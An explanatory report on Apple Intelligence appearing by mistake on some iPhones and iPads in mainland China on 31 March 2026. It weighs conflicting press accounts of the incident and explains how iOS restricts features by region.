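# The accidental release of Apple Intelligence in China in March 2026

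## What is Apple Intelligence, and who decides whether it can run in China?

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features, appeared on some iPhones and iPads in mainland China in the early hours of 31 March 2026, Beijing time, before the country's internet regulator had cleared it. Apple withdrew the features within hours and blamed a software glitch, as Ma (2026) reported in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*. Apple received a first clearance in July, opened a Chinese version to developers in November and plans to release it to the public in December 2026 with the iPhone software update iOS 27.3, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

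### What the features do

Generative AI is software that produces new text or images in response to a request. Many companies offer it as a chatbot in a separate app. Apple instead built it into the apps that iPhone owners already use. On 10 June 2024, it announced a long list of small functions under one name, Apple Intelligence (Apple, 2024).

The largest group of features deals with text. Writing Tools lets a user select a passage in an email, note or third-party app and have the phone proofread it, rewrite it in a friendlier or more professional tone, or reduce it to a paragraph, table or list of key points. The phone also summarizes long emails, groups of notifications and transcripts of recorded calls.

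Other functions edit, search and create pictures. Clean Up removes unwanted people or objects from the background of a photo, and users can search the Photos app by describing a picture in ordinary language. Image Playground creates images from a typed description, and Genmoji does the same for emoji. Apple later added Live Translation, which works in messages, phone calls and, with some AirPods, face-to-face conversations.

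Visual intelligence lets users point their phone's camera at a restaurant or product to get information about it. Apple (2024) said in October 2024 that users can also search Google for where to buy an item, or ask about it using ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI.

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, began accepting typed requests and got better at keeping track of what the user had just said. This improved Siri is a different product from Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that Apple announced in June 2026. Siri AI is not part of the planned launch in China.

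### Where a request goes

Apple Intelligence has three layers: a small model on the phone, a larger one on Apple's servers, and an outside chatbot.

The on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learned in training. Apple had to shrink it to fit on a phone. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training the model to work with parameters of only 2 bits each. At that size, the parameters take up roughly three-quarters of a gigabyte, compared with about six gigabytes at the more usual 16 bits. A language model also needs working memory for the text it has already read. Apple had the later part of the model reuse the earlier part's stored results, which cut this memory by 37.5%. Because the model runs on the phone, it needs no connection to a server, and the user's text stays on the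 device.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs on its own servers, to handle requests that are too demanding for a model of this size. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an account by the company's security engineers, explains that the service can't rely on end-to-end encryption, which protects messages between two people, because the server has to read a request to answer it. Apple therefore promises that the server uses the data only to answer the request, deletes it afterwards and never exposes it to Apple's staff. It publishes the server software for outside inspection, and an iPhone sends data only to servers that can prove they run a published version.

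In most countries the outside chatbot is ChatGPT, which is off until the user turns it on. Siri then asks before sending a request to ChatGPT, unless the user names ChatGPT in the request or has turned the confirmation off, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. OpenAI receives the request and any attached photo or document, along with details such as the country, language and type of device, but Apple hides the phone's IP address. If the user has not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train its models on the request, or store it unless the law requires it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI's own data policies apply.

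Suppose a user in Singapore drafts a long email in Chinese on an iPhone 16. They tap Proofread, and the on-device model corrects the text. Then they tap Summarize. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart Apple's software to see what happens next. A background program on the phone matches the type of request to a model, finds that the local one does not cover it, and passes the text to the part of the system that connects to Apple's servers. The phone encrypts the text and attaches one of its stored one-time tokens, which prove cryptographically that a device may use the service without showing whose device it is. It sends both through a relay that another company runs. The relay handles the phone's internet address but cannot read the text. A gateway then checks the token, and a server decrypts the email, runs the larger model and returns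 the summary.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the phone shows no notice when it sends a request to Apple's servers, and that no setting confines Apple Intelligence to the local model. Consent is required only for sending text to ChatGPT. If the user wants a new email written from scratch, the text goes to ChatGPT only if they have enabled it.

| Task | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, rewriting, changing the tone | On the device |
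| Automatic preview summaries in the Mail inbox | On the device |
| Image Playground, Genmoji, photo clean-up | On the device |
| Summaries on request, key points, lists and tables | Private Cloud Compute |
| Suggested replies in Mail, rewriting to the user's own instruction | Private Cloud Compute |
| Composing new text, questions that need broad knowledge | ChatGPT, if the user has enabled it |

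All but the last row come from tests by Dittmar and colleagues on a Mac with macOS 15.4, a system about a year older than the March release, so the division on an iPhone in March 2026 may have differed in places. Their paper is also inconsistent about what happens when a user merely switches the features on. They write that all of the user's emails then go to Private Cloud Compute for summarising, but in their test, which seems the better guide, the local model produced the automatic previews and only a summary that the user asked for went to the server.

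The researchers judge the privacy design itself mostly favourably. Apple's devices follow the company's published protocol, with some lapses. The researchers could use a single "one-time" token between two and five times, and they found a value stored beside each token that would let someone holding all the parts link one user's requests to each other. Apple gives all the parts only to the server that processes the request.

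In June 2026 Apple introduced a new generation of models that it built with Google. It includes a 20-billion-parameter model for the most capable devices and moves image creation from the phone to Apple's servers. None of this was public in March.

### Which iPhones can run it

The only iPhones that can run Apple Intelligence are the 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and all models from the iPhone 16 onwards, including the iPhone Air. The standard iPhone 15, which Apple released alongside the 15 Pro in 2023, cannot run it.

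John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, said in 2024 that an older phone could run the models in theory, but too slowly to be useful. He cited as factors the rate at which a device moves data and the size of its Neural Engine, the part of an Apple chip that handles AI calculations. iDrop News' *Here's Why Apple Intelligence Will Require an iPhone 15 Pro* (2024) argues that memory explains more. Apple's M1 chip for computers and its A14 chip for phones, both from 2020, have the same Neural Engine, which performs 11 trillion operations a second. Machines with the M1 can run Apple Intelligence, but phones with the A14, which have 4 or 6 gigabytes of memory, cannot. The iPhone 15 Pro models were the first iPhones with 8 gigabytes.

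The comparison rules out the Neural Engine as the only obstacle. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the amount of memory, because an M1 also moves data in and out of memory faster than an A14 does. Apple's executives said only that "RAM is one of the pieces". Tom's Guide's *The real reason Apple Intelligence won't work on older iPhones* also reports this remark, along with analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's observation that every compatible device seems to have at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

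A suitable phone also needs enough storage for the models. In iOS 27, the autumn 2026 version, they take up to 8 gigabytes on most supported iPhones and up to 14 on the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro models. Because of the hardware limit, owners of older or cheaper iPhones in China could not have received the March release, however widely it spread.

### The launch outside China

Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features on 28 October 2024 with iOS 18.1. They worked in most regions if the device and Siri were both set to US English, so press accounts are slightly misleading when they call this the US launch, as they usually do. Versions for Britain, Australia, Canada and other English-speaking countries were due that December, along with ChatGPT, image generation and visual intelligence.

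iPhone and iPad users in the European Union had to wait until 31 March 2025. On that day Apple (2025) released iOS 18.4, which brought them the features for the first time and added eight languages, among them Simplified Chinese. (The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* puts the European launch in April, but Apple's own announcement carries the March date.)

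Simplified Chinese is the standard script of mainland China, and Singapore uses it too. Apple thus had Chinese-language features on the market exactly one year before they appeared on mainland phones by mistake, so language was no longer what kept them out. Apple still excluded the mainland. According to its support page, the features do not work on devices bought in mainland China, or on devices bought elsewhere if the user is in the mainland and has an Apple account registered there.

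### The regulator and the mainland

The exception exists because of Chinese regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, supervises online content and the generative AI services that companies offer to the public. The main rules for these services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which China adopted in 2023.

A company that wants to offer such a service to the Chinese public must first register it with the CAC. The Chinese term for this registration is *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing". Newspapers often call it "approval", "clearance" or a "licence" instead, because a company has to complete it before launching the service and, according to The Next Web, the process includes a security evaluation.

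Apple and the CAC therefore both have a say in whether Apple Intelligence runs on a phone in China. Apple controls the software and can make a feature available or withhold it, while the CAC determines whether Apple may lawfully make it available. CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026) quotes, from Chinese media, a statement Apple made after the March release: "The roll-out timing of Apple Intelligence depends on regulatory approval". Apple's settings usually match the regulator's position, but for a few hours on 31 March they made features available without that approval. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is also involved because it issues the permits that phones need to connect to Chinese networks, and Apple needed new ones later in 2026.

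The filing requirement applies in mainland China but not in Hong Kong or Macau, which belong to China but have their own legal systems. Press reports that Apple Intelligence is unavailable "in China" also refer only to the mainland. Parts of it, including the writing and image tools, were already available in Hong Kong when the features appeared on the mainland, The Next Web reports. Apple's list of supported languages also has an entry for voicemail summaries in the traditional Chinese of Hong Kong.

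Even with a filing, Apple could not have sold the same product in mainland China as it does elsewhere. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and Apple limits its ChatGPT extension to places where OpenAI does. China also blocks Google's services, including the image search that visual intelligence uses. For substitutes, Apple turned to Chinese companies, chiefly Alibaba, whose Qwen models replace ChatGPT in the version planned for December.

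## What happened on iPhones in China on 31 March 2026?

Apple Intelligence appeared in mainland China some time after midnight on Tuesday, 31 March 2026, and Apple had probably withdrawn it by about 4 am. Beijing was 12 hours ahead of New York, where it was Monday afternoon, so American outlets tend to date the release to 30 March and Chinese outlets to 31 March.

Apple gave no start or end time in its reported statements that day, so this outline of events relies on the timestamps of news stories. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds Fourth iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5 Betas to Developers* (2026) lists the minute when the site reported the first beta of iOS 26.5, a developer test version that some people confused with the March release. AppleInsider (2026) updated its story at 4:09 pm Eastern time to report that the features lacked approval. The *China Daily* article by Ma, which includes Apple's explanation,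 shows when the newspaper last updated it.

| Beijing time | US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, after midnight | 30 March, after noon | Apple Intelligence appears in Settings on some devices |
| 31 March, 1:39 am | 30 March, 1:39 pm | MacRumors reports the first iOS 26.5 beta |
| 31 March, 4:09 am | 30 March, 4:09 pm | AppleInsider adds that the features lack approval; Apple has probably withdrawn them by now |
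| 31 March, 5:09 pm | 31 March, 5:09 am | *China Daily* updates its story with Apple's statement |

### A new entry in Settings

iPhone owners were the first to report that the Settings app on some phones in China now listed "Apple Intelligence and Siri" instead of "Siri". L0vetodream, an account known for leaks about Apple, helped spread the news. The screenshots that AppleInsider described had the same layout and labels as in English-speaking countries, with a switch for Apple Intelligence at the top. Some translations called the feature "Apple Smart" because its Chinese name uses *zhineng*, which can mean "intelligent" or "smart".

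Apple already had Chinese menus from the version it offered outside the mainland, so the polished menus in the screenshots are weak evidence that it had nearly finished adapting the product for China. Republic World's *Apple Intelligence China Launch Glitch* nevertheless took them as a sign that the work was almost done.

Chinese technology bloggers found the new entry on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models running iOS 26.4, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). The phones were made for sale in mainland China, and Apple normally excludes such phones from Apple Intelligence. The hardware requirement was the same as in other countries, but the reported software version was newer than iOS 18.4, the minimum for the Chinese-language features elsewhere. Either the release depended on something in iOS 26.4, or the people who posted about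 it simply had the latest version.

Installing iOS 26.4 can't have been enough by itself. Apple had released it on 24 March, according to AppleInsider, and owners of suitable phones had been using it for about a week without seeing the new entry. CnTechPost wrote that the features reached users who had updated their devices on 31 March. That may be true of some users, but it doesn't show whether updating that day made any difference.

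After a user turned on the switch, the phone had to download the on-device models before everything would work. Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) puts the download at about 9.5 gigabytes, but this July article gets the date of the release wrong, so the figure may be unreliable. If it is right, the download would have taken nearly 13 minutes on a connection of 100 megabits per second. Some users who found the switch late may never have got to try the features.

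Those who did finish reported having most of the familiar functions: live translation, visual intelligence, photo clean-up, writing tools, AI-generated emoji and Image Playground. City News Service reported that they could also start visual intelligence with the Camera Control button on the iPhone 16 and later models. The Next Web reported that the features were labelled beta. Some screenshots showed responses that identified the model as Baidu's ERNIE, but a chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence of which model is answering.

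### Was it a launch?

At first it was reasonable to think that Apple had launched the features on purpose, because its 50th anniversary was the next day and its chief executive, Tim Cook, had recently attended one of the celebrations in Chengdu. Christoffel, in *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports*, considered an accident or a test possible but concluded that Apple had meant to do it, because the features seemed to have reached so many people. AppleInsider was more careful. It found no press release and no mention of Apple Intelligence on the front page of Apple's regional App Store.

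Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who often reports Apple's plans before the company announces them, then wrote on X that Apple had launched the features "in error" (post reproduced in full in MacTech, 2026). He said the product had "been ready to go for months" but lacked approval, that no launch was imminent, and that Apple had already taken it offline. He added that "this isn't tied to the iOS 26.5 beta".

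In a follow-up post, Gurman explained why he thought it was a mistake. Benzinga's *Mark Gurman Dismisses Apple Intelligence China Launch As Error* quotes one of his reasons: "Apple wouldn't launch AI in its most important market without an announcement". MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026) lists two others: Apple would not launch in the middle of the night in China, and the features used Google's reverse image search, which China blocks.

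The time of night is the weakest of these reasons. A launch meant only for China would probably have followed Chinese working hours, but Apple often releases software in the morning in California, which is night in China, and the iOS 26.5 beta came out during those same hours. The dependence on Google is much harder to explain as a deliberate choice, since Apple would have been launching a feature that could not work properly for its intended users.

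All of this was still inference. Gurman's report that Apple had no approval and had withdrawn the features was firmer, and Apple confirmed both points later that day.

Gurman's first post reported both the missing approval and the withdrawal. AppleInsider cited him for the missing approval in an update at 4:09 am, Beijing time, so the features had been withdrawn by then, unless AppleInsider was relying on a different message from him.

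Users saw only that the new entry disappeared. heise online's *Apple Intelligence*, a German report, adds that Apple removed "corresponding documentation" as well as the switch. If so, Apple may have prepared help pages for Chinese users, which would fit Gurman's claim that the product had been ready for months. But heise online doesn't describe the documents, so this is weak evidence.

### Apple's explanation

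Apple's first answers came from support staff. One told a reporter from the Chinese outlet Xinhuanghe that Apple had not officially introduced Apple Intelligence in the mainland and that no details of the underlying model were available, City News Service reported. Another described the appearance of AI functions after a system update as a "normal technical situation", according to International Business Times UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval* (2026). That sounds like a stock reply, and it does not match what Apple itself told Chinese newsrooms the same day.

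*China Daily*, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state, published the fullest version of Apple's statement. Apple told the paper that a bug had briefly given users access to AI models usually limited to other regions, and that it had quickly found and fixed the bug. Apple also said it was taking part in China's regulatory process for AI models and looked forward to introducing the features once it had clearance.

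Apple gave a similar answer to Cailian, a Chinese financial news service. CnTechPost, citing Cailian, reported that Apple acknowledged Chinese devices had briefly been able to download and enable Apple Intelligence. Apple was therefore admitting to more than a display error, such as a stray menu entry that did nothing.

Apple told *National Business Daily*, a Chinese business newspaper, that it had not formally launched the service. City News Service also reported this statement, adding that Apple said it had fixed the glitch and was working to bring the features to China.

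The three versions agree on the main points: a software fault, a quick fix and no launch before approval. Only the *China Daily* version mentions models from other regions, which is relevant to whether users received a foreign or a Chinese product. As reported, none explains what caused the fault or how many devices it affected.

International coverage made Apple seem less open. Benzinga and The Next Web both asked Apple for comment and reported no reply. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)* that Apple had made no official statement, and also relayed a Shanghai lawyer's warning of possible penalties. Apple did respond on 31 March, but to Chinese media and while most of the United States was asleep.

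### Where the accounts conflict

Reports differ on how long the features stayed available. CnTechPost put it at about three hours, and Abdullahi wrote "a few hours". In July, Wallstreetcn gave a figure of about one hour and attributed it to Gurman. The March posts by Gurman that MacTech and Benzinga quote don't give a duration.

The three-hour figure is better supported, because it comes from coverage at the time and agrees with Abdullahi's looser description. However, CnTechPost doesn't explain how it arrived at the number, and the timestamps are compatible with either figure. If Apple withdrew the features by 4:09 am, they must have appeared by about 1:09 am to be up for three hours, but could have appeared as late as 3 am if they were up for only one. The shorter figure may also come from a user who first noticed the new entry at 3 am and so reported that it lasted an hour.

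Reports also differ on whether users who had already turned the features on could keep them. City News Service said on 31 March that they could not, and that even those who had downloaded the model lost access. Wallstreetcn wrote that users who had activated the features could keep using them, while most others could no longer turn them on.

The report that Apple revoked access is more credible, because City News Service is based in Shanghai and published it the same day, whereas Wallstreetcn was repeating the story three and a half months later with the wrong date. Wallstreetcn's version may still be partly true. If Apple blocked new activations first and disabled the existing ones later, a report written in between would have matched that version. Apple's statements do not settle the question, because the company said that it had fixed the fault but not what happened on phones where the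 features were already running.

Nearly all of the coverage mentions only iPhones, but Ma refers to "some iPhone and iPad users" in a sentence reporting what Apple had confirmed. This is good evidence that the fault extended to iPads. The other reporters worked mainly from screenshots that iPhone owners had posted, and none denied that iPads were affected. It is less clear whether many iPad owners noticed anything in the middle of the night.

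No source gives the number of people affected. TechNode, MacRumors and Ma wrote only of "some" users. Christoffel's impression that the release was widespread came from social media posts, which can make a few hundred users seem like many more. City News Service counted more than 320,000 views of Gurman's post, but that measures interest in the story. Far fewer people must have turned the features on than owned a suitable phone, because it was night and the switch was available for a few hours at most.

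### The confusion with iOS 26.5

Several reports wrongly treated the release as part of the iOS 26.5 beta. The mistake seems to have started with L0vetodream, who said Apple Intelligence had come up during installation of that version. AppleInsider repeated this and reasoned that Apple would not promote the features until it released iOS 26.5 to everyone. Republic World wrote that Apple Intelligence had appeared "through the iOS 26.5 beta".

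Bloggers also saw the new AI menu on phones with iOS 26.4, so it did not require the iOS 26.5 beta. Gurman denied any link between the two. The beta came out the same night in China, so an owner who installed it and then found the menu would naturally assume that the beta had caused it. L0vetodream's observation may well have been accurate, because a phone with iOS 26.5 also meets a requirement of iOS 26.4 or later.

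9to5Mac found no new Siri or Apple Intelligence features in the first iOS 26.5 beta. This does little to confirm or rule out the reports from China, because the features that appeared there were new only to China, and a reviewer in the United States already had them.

### Was there another release in July?

Read literally, Wallstreetcn's article implies that Apple accidentally released Apple Intelligence in China twice. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence had completed its filing a week earlier. Wallstreetcn reported this and added that on the same day Gurman had revealed that Apple released a beta version to iPhone users in mainland China and shut it down after about an hour.

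The details in Wallstreetcn's account match the March release. It describes the same requirement of iOS 26.4 and an iPhone 15 Pro, much the same list of features and the same problem with Google's image search. It also reports Gurman's explanation that the Apple Intelligence release had nothing to do with the first beta of iOS 26.5, "released on the same day". MacRumors' reports show that Apple released that beta on 30 March, US time, and had reached the fourth by 27 April, so the day in question could not have been in July.

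The most likely explanation is that the writer mistook an old report of the March release for news. In that report, "the same day" would have meant the day of the beta, but in an article about the filing it meant 15 July.

Wallstreetcn's dating error matters because the site also used the supposed July release to judge how close Apple was to a launch. It concluded that Apple still had to replace Google's image search before offering the features to the public. That conclusion was reasonable for the software people had seen in March, but it isn't evidence of what Apple's Chinese version contained in July.

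## Did users receive the Chinese version or the foreign one?

Users most likely received the foreign version. Apple told *China Daily* that a bug had opened access to AI models from other regions, and several smaller details fit that account. The main evidence against it is a set of screenshots in which the assistant said it was based on ERNIE, a family of models from the Chinese company Baidu.

The competing explanation is that Apple had finished a separate version for China and released it too early. Either could have happened. Apple had offered its features in Simplified Chinese elsewhere for a year, so if the regional block failed, phones in mainland China could have immediately received a working product in Chinese. But companies also load new products onto their servers before launch, and someone could have switched on the China version before the regulator cleared it.

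### Apple's own account

In Ma's paraphrase of Apple's statement, the models were "normally available only in other regions". That description fits poorly with an early release of the Chinese version, which was still waiting for clearance and so was not normally available anywhere.

MacDailyNews' *Apple trains proprietary AI model for China alongside Alibaba* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Apple worked closely with Alibaba to train its own, separate large language model for the Chinese market. The report dates from August, so the model may not have existed in March. If it did, Apple's phrase seems to exclude it.

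Apple was in the best position to know which models the phones had downloaded, but it also had some reason to prefer this account, because a failed regional block sounds more innocent than launching a product that the regulator was still examining. Yet the account also reflected badly on Apple, since it meant admitting to a state-owned newspaper that people in China had been able to use foreign AI models. The bigger weakness is that the sentence is a journalist's paraphrase, and nothing similar appears in Apple's other reported statements.

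### The Google clue

Gurman's remark about Google's reverse image search could show which version the phones had, because a Chinese version would have needed a substitute.

News outlets interpreted Gurman's remark differently. The Next Web wrote that the feature relied on Google "as briefly deployed", and City News Service wrote that the system "appeared to rely" on it. Both took him to be describing the phones in China. MacRumors wrote only that the feature "currently uses" Google, while Abdullahi wrote that Apple Intelligence works this way in other markets.

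If Gurman had seen evidence that mainland phones were using Google, his remark is strong evidence that they had the foreign version. But he may only have been recalling how the product works abroad and assuming that these phones had the foreign version, in which case his remark is no evidence for it. He offered it as a reason to think the release was accidental, which makes more sense if he knew something about these particular phones. All four outlets were relaying Gurman, so their agreement adds no further evidence.

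### How a Chinese version looks in use

*连夜实测 iPhone 国行 AI，亮点和槽点都在这了* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), offers a useful comparison. It appeared on 4 November, when Apple opened the Chinese version to developers, and used an iPhone 16 Pro with a beta of iOS 27.3.

Holding down the camera button opened visual intelligence, which had the options Ask, Translate and Search. Alibaba's Qwen answered questions under Ask. Baidu supplied the image results under Search by default, and installed apps that support visual search, such as the shopping app Dewu, could add their own. Writing Tools had an option to compose text with Qwen. When the tester asked Siri the price of a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai, Siri showed an answer from Qwen and linked to the Qwen app.

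The test also revealed ordinary beta faults. The Photos app occasionally crashed, the phone became warm, and removing a bicycle from beside a flower in a photo left traces around the flower's edges. The tester could not find natural-language search or automatic memory films, two of the announced photo functions. Even the approved version was therefore incomplete in its first beta, so a missing function in March would not by itself show that users had the foreign version.

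| | Version sold abroad | Chinese version in November | Reports from March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | Google | Baidu by default | Google, according to Gurman |
| Outside chatbot | ChatGPT | Qwen | None listed among the features |
| Image Playground | Included | Not among the announced features | Included |

Qwen's absence from the March reports is some evidence that users received the foreign version. City News Service, CnTechPost and The Next Web all listed functions that users had found, and none of the lists includes Qwen. In the November version, Qwen's name appears in several places where a curious user would look first. Users in March asked the assistant which model it was using, which suggests that the screen did not tell them. However, they had only a few hours in the middle of the night to explore, and an early Chinese version might have kept Qwen off until the user enabled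 it, as Apple does with ChatGPT abroad.

ChatGPT is also missing from the lists, although it is part of the foreign version. Qwen's absence is stronger evidence of which version users received, because the separate restriction that keeps ChatGPT out of mainland China may have kept working when the main one failed.

Image Playground is weak evidence that users received the foreign version. City News Service listed it among the functions that users reported in March, but it is missing from 凤凰网's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026), a news portal's guide to the features Apple announced for China in October. The guide may be incomplete. Apple may also have dropped Image Playground from the Chinese version after March, since the company moved image creation from the phone to its servers in the new generation of models.

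City News Service's article refers to a "beta version labeled for the Chinese mainland", which suggests that users received the Chinese version. If users saw that label on their screens, it would be strong evidence that Apple had made the software for China. But the article summarises social media posts without reproducing the label, and The Next Web mentions only a beta label. The posts may have used the word *guohang*, which Chinese buyers apply to goods made for the mainland market. A phrase such as "*guohang* Apple Intelligence" could mean a special Chinese edition, or just Apple Intelligence running on a mainland iPhone.

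### Was the Chinese version ready?

The best-known argument for an early Chinese release is Gurman's statement, reproduced by MacTech, that Apple Intelligence had "been ready to go for months". The natural reading is that the product that appeared was the one that had been ready. But a version that still depended on Google was not ready for China, so his two posts are consistent only if they were about different things or if "ready" meant nearly ready.

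TechNode's *Apple Intelligence briefly appears in Chinese mainland before withdrawal* (2026) also took the incident as a sign that the feature might be technically ready for the mainland. That follows only if users received the Chinese version. If they received the foreign one, the incident shows that a block failed, but not how far Apple had got with its Chinese partners.

Later discoveries suggest that Apple was still adding Chinese components after March. In July, 凤凰网's *苹果智能入华，阿里百度赢麻* (2026) reported that the beta of iOS 27 contained code for Baidu Visual Search. 林's *上线仅一天，苹果中国官网下线Apple智能使用阿里千问* (2026) described a guide to using Qwen on a Mac that appeared on Apple's Chinese website on 8 August and was gone the next day. The guide was for macOS 26.6 or later, whereas the phones in March were running iOS 26.4.

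Neither discovery proves that the Chinese version was unfinished in March. The requirement applied to Macs, and Apple may have set it for reasons unrelated to Qwen. Apple could also have tested the Chinese components privately, in which case Gurman may have been right that a version was ready. But that version was probably not part of the iOS 26.4 software on people's phones.

### Why did the assistant name ERNIE?

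In the screenshots that City News Service described, users asked the assistant which model it was based on, and it answered ERNIE. The leaker L0vetodream also believed that Apple was using Wenxin Yiyan, Baidu's chatbot. AppleInsider reported this belief without giving the leaker's reasons, so the belief may rest on the same screenshots.

Baidu's involvement was plausible. *百度、字节、腾讯 谁能吃下“苹果* (2025), in the Chongqing business newspaper 重庆商报, relayed a December 2024 report that engineers from Apple and Baidu were working to improve ERNIE 4.0, but that the work was not going smoothly. AppleInsider mentions that a deal with Baidu reportedly faltered that month over technical and privacy issues. In July 2026, however, Baidu confirmed that it was developing Chinese functions with Apple, mainly for Siri and visual search, according to 凤凰网. The portal also relayed a foreign press report that Qwen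 would handle about 65% of the tasks and ERNIE about 35%.

An early Chinese version could therefore have contained ERNIE. But in the version that 爱范儿 tested in November, Siri passed the question about flights to Qwen, and Baidu appeared as an image search provider. If the March release was the Chinese version, the assistant would probably have named Qwen.

The answer is also weak evidence because a language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, and it normally can't check its own file name or the server it runs on. It can give the right name if its developer trained it to give that name, or put the name in hidden instructions placed before the user's question.

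A model that has been neither trained nor instructed to say who made it answers from patterns in its training text. That text may include many published conversations in which another chatbot introduces itself, and developers sometimes train a model directly on another model's answers. If someone asks an Apple model in Chinese who made it, and Apple has not trained it to answer that question, its most likely answer may be the name of a well-known Chinese chatbot, such as Baidu's. Hidden instructions can also make the answer misleading, because a company can tell a model to give a product's name instead of the name of the model's supplier.

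Users of the foreign version could have asked Apple's models through Shortcuts, an app that automates tasks and can get responses from the models on the device or on Private Cloud Compute (Apple, 2025). City News Service doesn't say whether the people in the screenshots used Shortcuts or Siri, how many of them got this answer, or whether they got it again when they repeated the question. A record of the servers the phone contacted, or the names of the model files it downloaded, would have been much better evidence.

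### Could the conflicting reports all be true?

Differences in internet connections could explain some of the confusion. On an ordinary mainland connection, an iPhone might have shown a Google option but failed to load any results. The same phone could have loaded them through a VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, or with a foreign SIM card. Features that run on the device, such as proofreading and photo clean-up, would have worked on any of these connections once the phone had downloaded the models.

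This does not explain ERNIE, because when China blocks a request to Google, the request fails rather than going to a Chinese company.

A mixture of foreign and mainland settings could explain both. 重庆商报 noted in January 2025 that Baidu was the default search engine for Siri and Safari in China. If this was still true in March 2026, a phone could have run Apple's foreign models and used Google for visual intelligence while Siri still sent web searches to Baidu. An answer from ERNIE could then have appeared on the screen even though Apple Intelligence itself did not use ERNIE. No report shows that this happened, but the explanation requires only one unusual event, the failure of the regional block.

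Apple may instead have released a Chinese version in which it had added ERNIE but not yet replaced Google's image search. This would explain the screenshots and make Gurman's "ready to go" nearly true. However, it contradicts Apple's statement about models from other regions and does not explain Qwen's absence.

Users therefore probably received the foreign version, with a probability of perhaps 80%. Some doubt remains because the case depends heavily on one paraphrased sentence from Apple, and because Gurman may not have seen what the phones were doing. The ERNIE screenshots lower the probability only a little, since they have several possible causes and don't fit the later Chinese product well either.

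### What the foreign version lacked

If users received the foreign version, they were using generative AI without the controls that China requires. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's model must include a real-time filter to satisfy the CAC, whose evaluation covers sensitive political and social questions. Apple had no reason to build such a filter into a product for Singapore or the United States. Its general safeguards would still have applied, but Apple did not design them to enforce Chinese censorship.

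How much this mattered depends on the function. Removing a stranger from a photo raises few political questions. A user could have asked Writing Tools to polish a paragraph about a subject that Chinese censors suppress, and the foreign model would have had no China-specific rule against helping. Questions typed into Shortcuts could more easily have led to forbidden answers, because the model would have supplied the content itself.

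Even without the filter, users did not have an uncensored internet. China's network controls still blocked Google's image results for anyone without a way around them, and nothing in the reported feature lists suggests that users could reach ChatGPT. City News Service and The Next Web both describe what people found, and neither mentions politically sensitive output.

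## How can Apple switch a feature on or off in one country?

Apple ships the same iOS to every country and blocks individual features through checks that run on the phone. For each restricted feature, a background program collects facts about the phone and its owner, compares them with a rule and stores whether the phone is eligible. Apple can change some of these rules from its servers, so a feature can appear or disappear without a software update.

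Apple has published little about this eligibility system. The most detailed public account, *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024), was published a month before the first Apple Intelligence features came out. It relies on Kyle Ye's open-source reconstruction of Apple's code and includes a warning that it may contain errors. Some details had probably changed by March 2026, and later evidence is mostly scattered posts by users and developers.

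### From facts to an answer

In 2023, 9to5Mac's *iOS 16 has new hidden system to restrict specific features* reported that most of Apple's regional limits depended on the phone's settings or on where the hardware came from. By then, South Korea and the European Union had passed laws that forced Apple to allow outside payment systems and, in the EU, rival app stores. Apple wanted to offer these only where the law required them, so it needed a more reliable way to tell where a user was. *How iOS Geographically Restricts New Features* quotes Adam Demasi, who dates the new system to iOS 17.4.

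The checks start with facts about the device. An internal database called MobileGestalt holds the model, the hardware's abilities and the market Apple made the phone for. A phone made for mainland China has the region code CH and a model number ending in CH/A. A separate entry, named "green-tea", also marks it as a Chinese-market device. Another entry records whether the hardware can run generative models. These facts stay the same when the owner moves abroad or changes the language, so a block that depends on them stays in place.

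The phone also estimates which country it is in. A program called countryd combines the phone's GPS position, the country code that nearby Wi-Fi routers broadcast, and information from the SIM card or mobile network. It also uses the estimates of nearby devices, according to Apple's technical description, quoted in *How iOS Restricts Features by Region*. Demasi explains that several sources have to agree before the phone unlocks a feature. A single misleading signal, such as one from a router imported from another country, should therefore not be enough to make the phone misidentify its country.

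The remaining facts are the country of the user's Apple account, the language of the phone and the language of Siri. Apple's *About alternative app distribution* describes one such check, for rival app stores in Brazil, Japan and the EU. The account and the phone's physical location must both match. The phone checks its own eligibility and sends Apple only the result, so Apple does not collect its location.

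Each restricted feature has its own rule. Apple names most of the rules after chemical elements. Hydrogen, for example, covers rival app stores, and Iron covers using an iPhone from a Mac's screen. The rule for Apple Intelligence is called Greymatter.

A rule can contain several sets of conditions, and a device qualifies if it meets every condition in at least one set. In the 2024 rule for outside payment systems, one set required an EU account and a location in the EU, and another required a South Korean account and an iPhone or iPad. (According to the article's explanation, the device had to be in South Korea, but the file it reproduces checks the account's country.) The rule also let users keep the feature for 30 days after they stopped qualifying.

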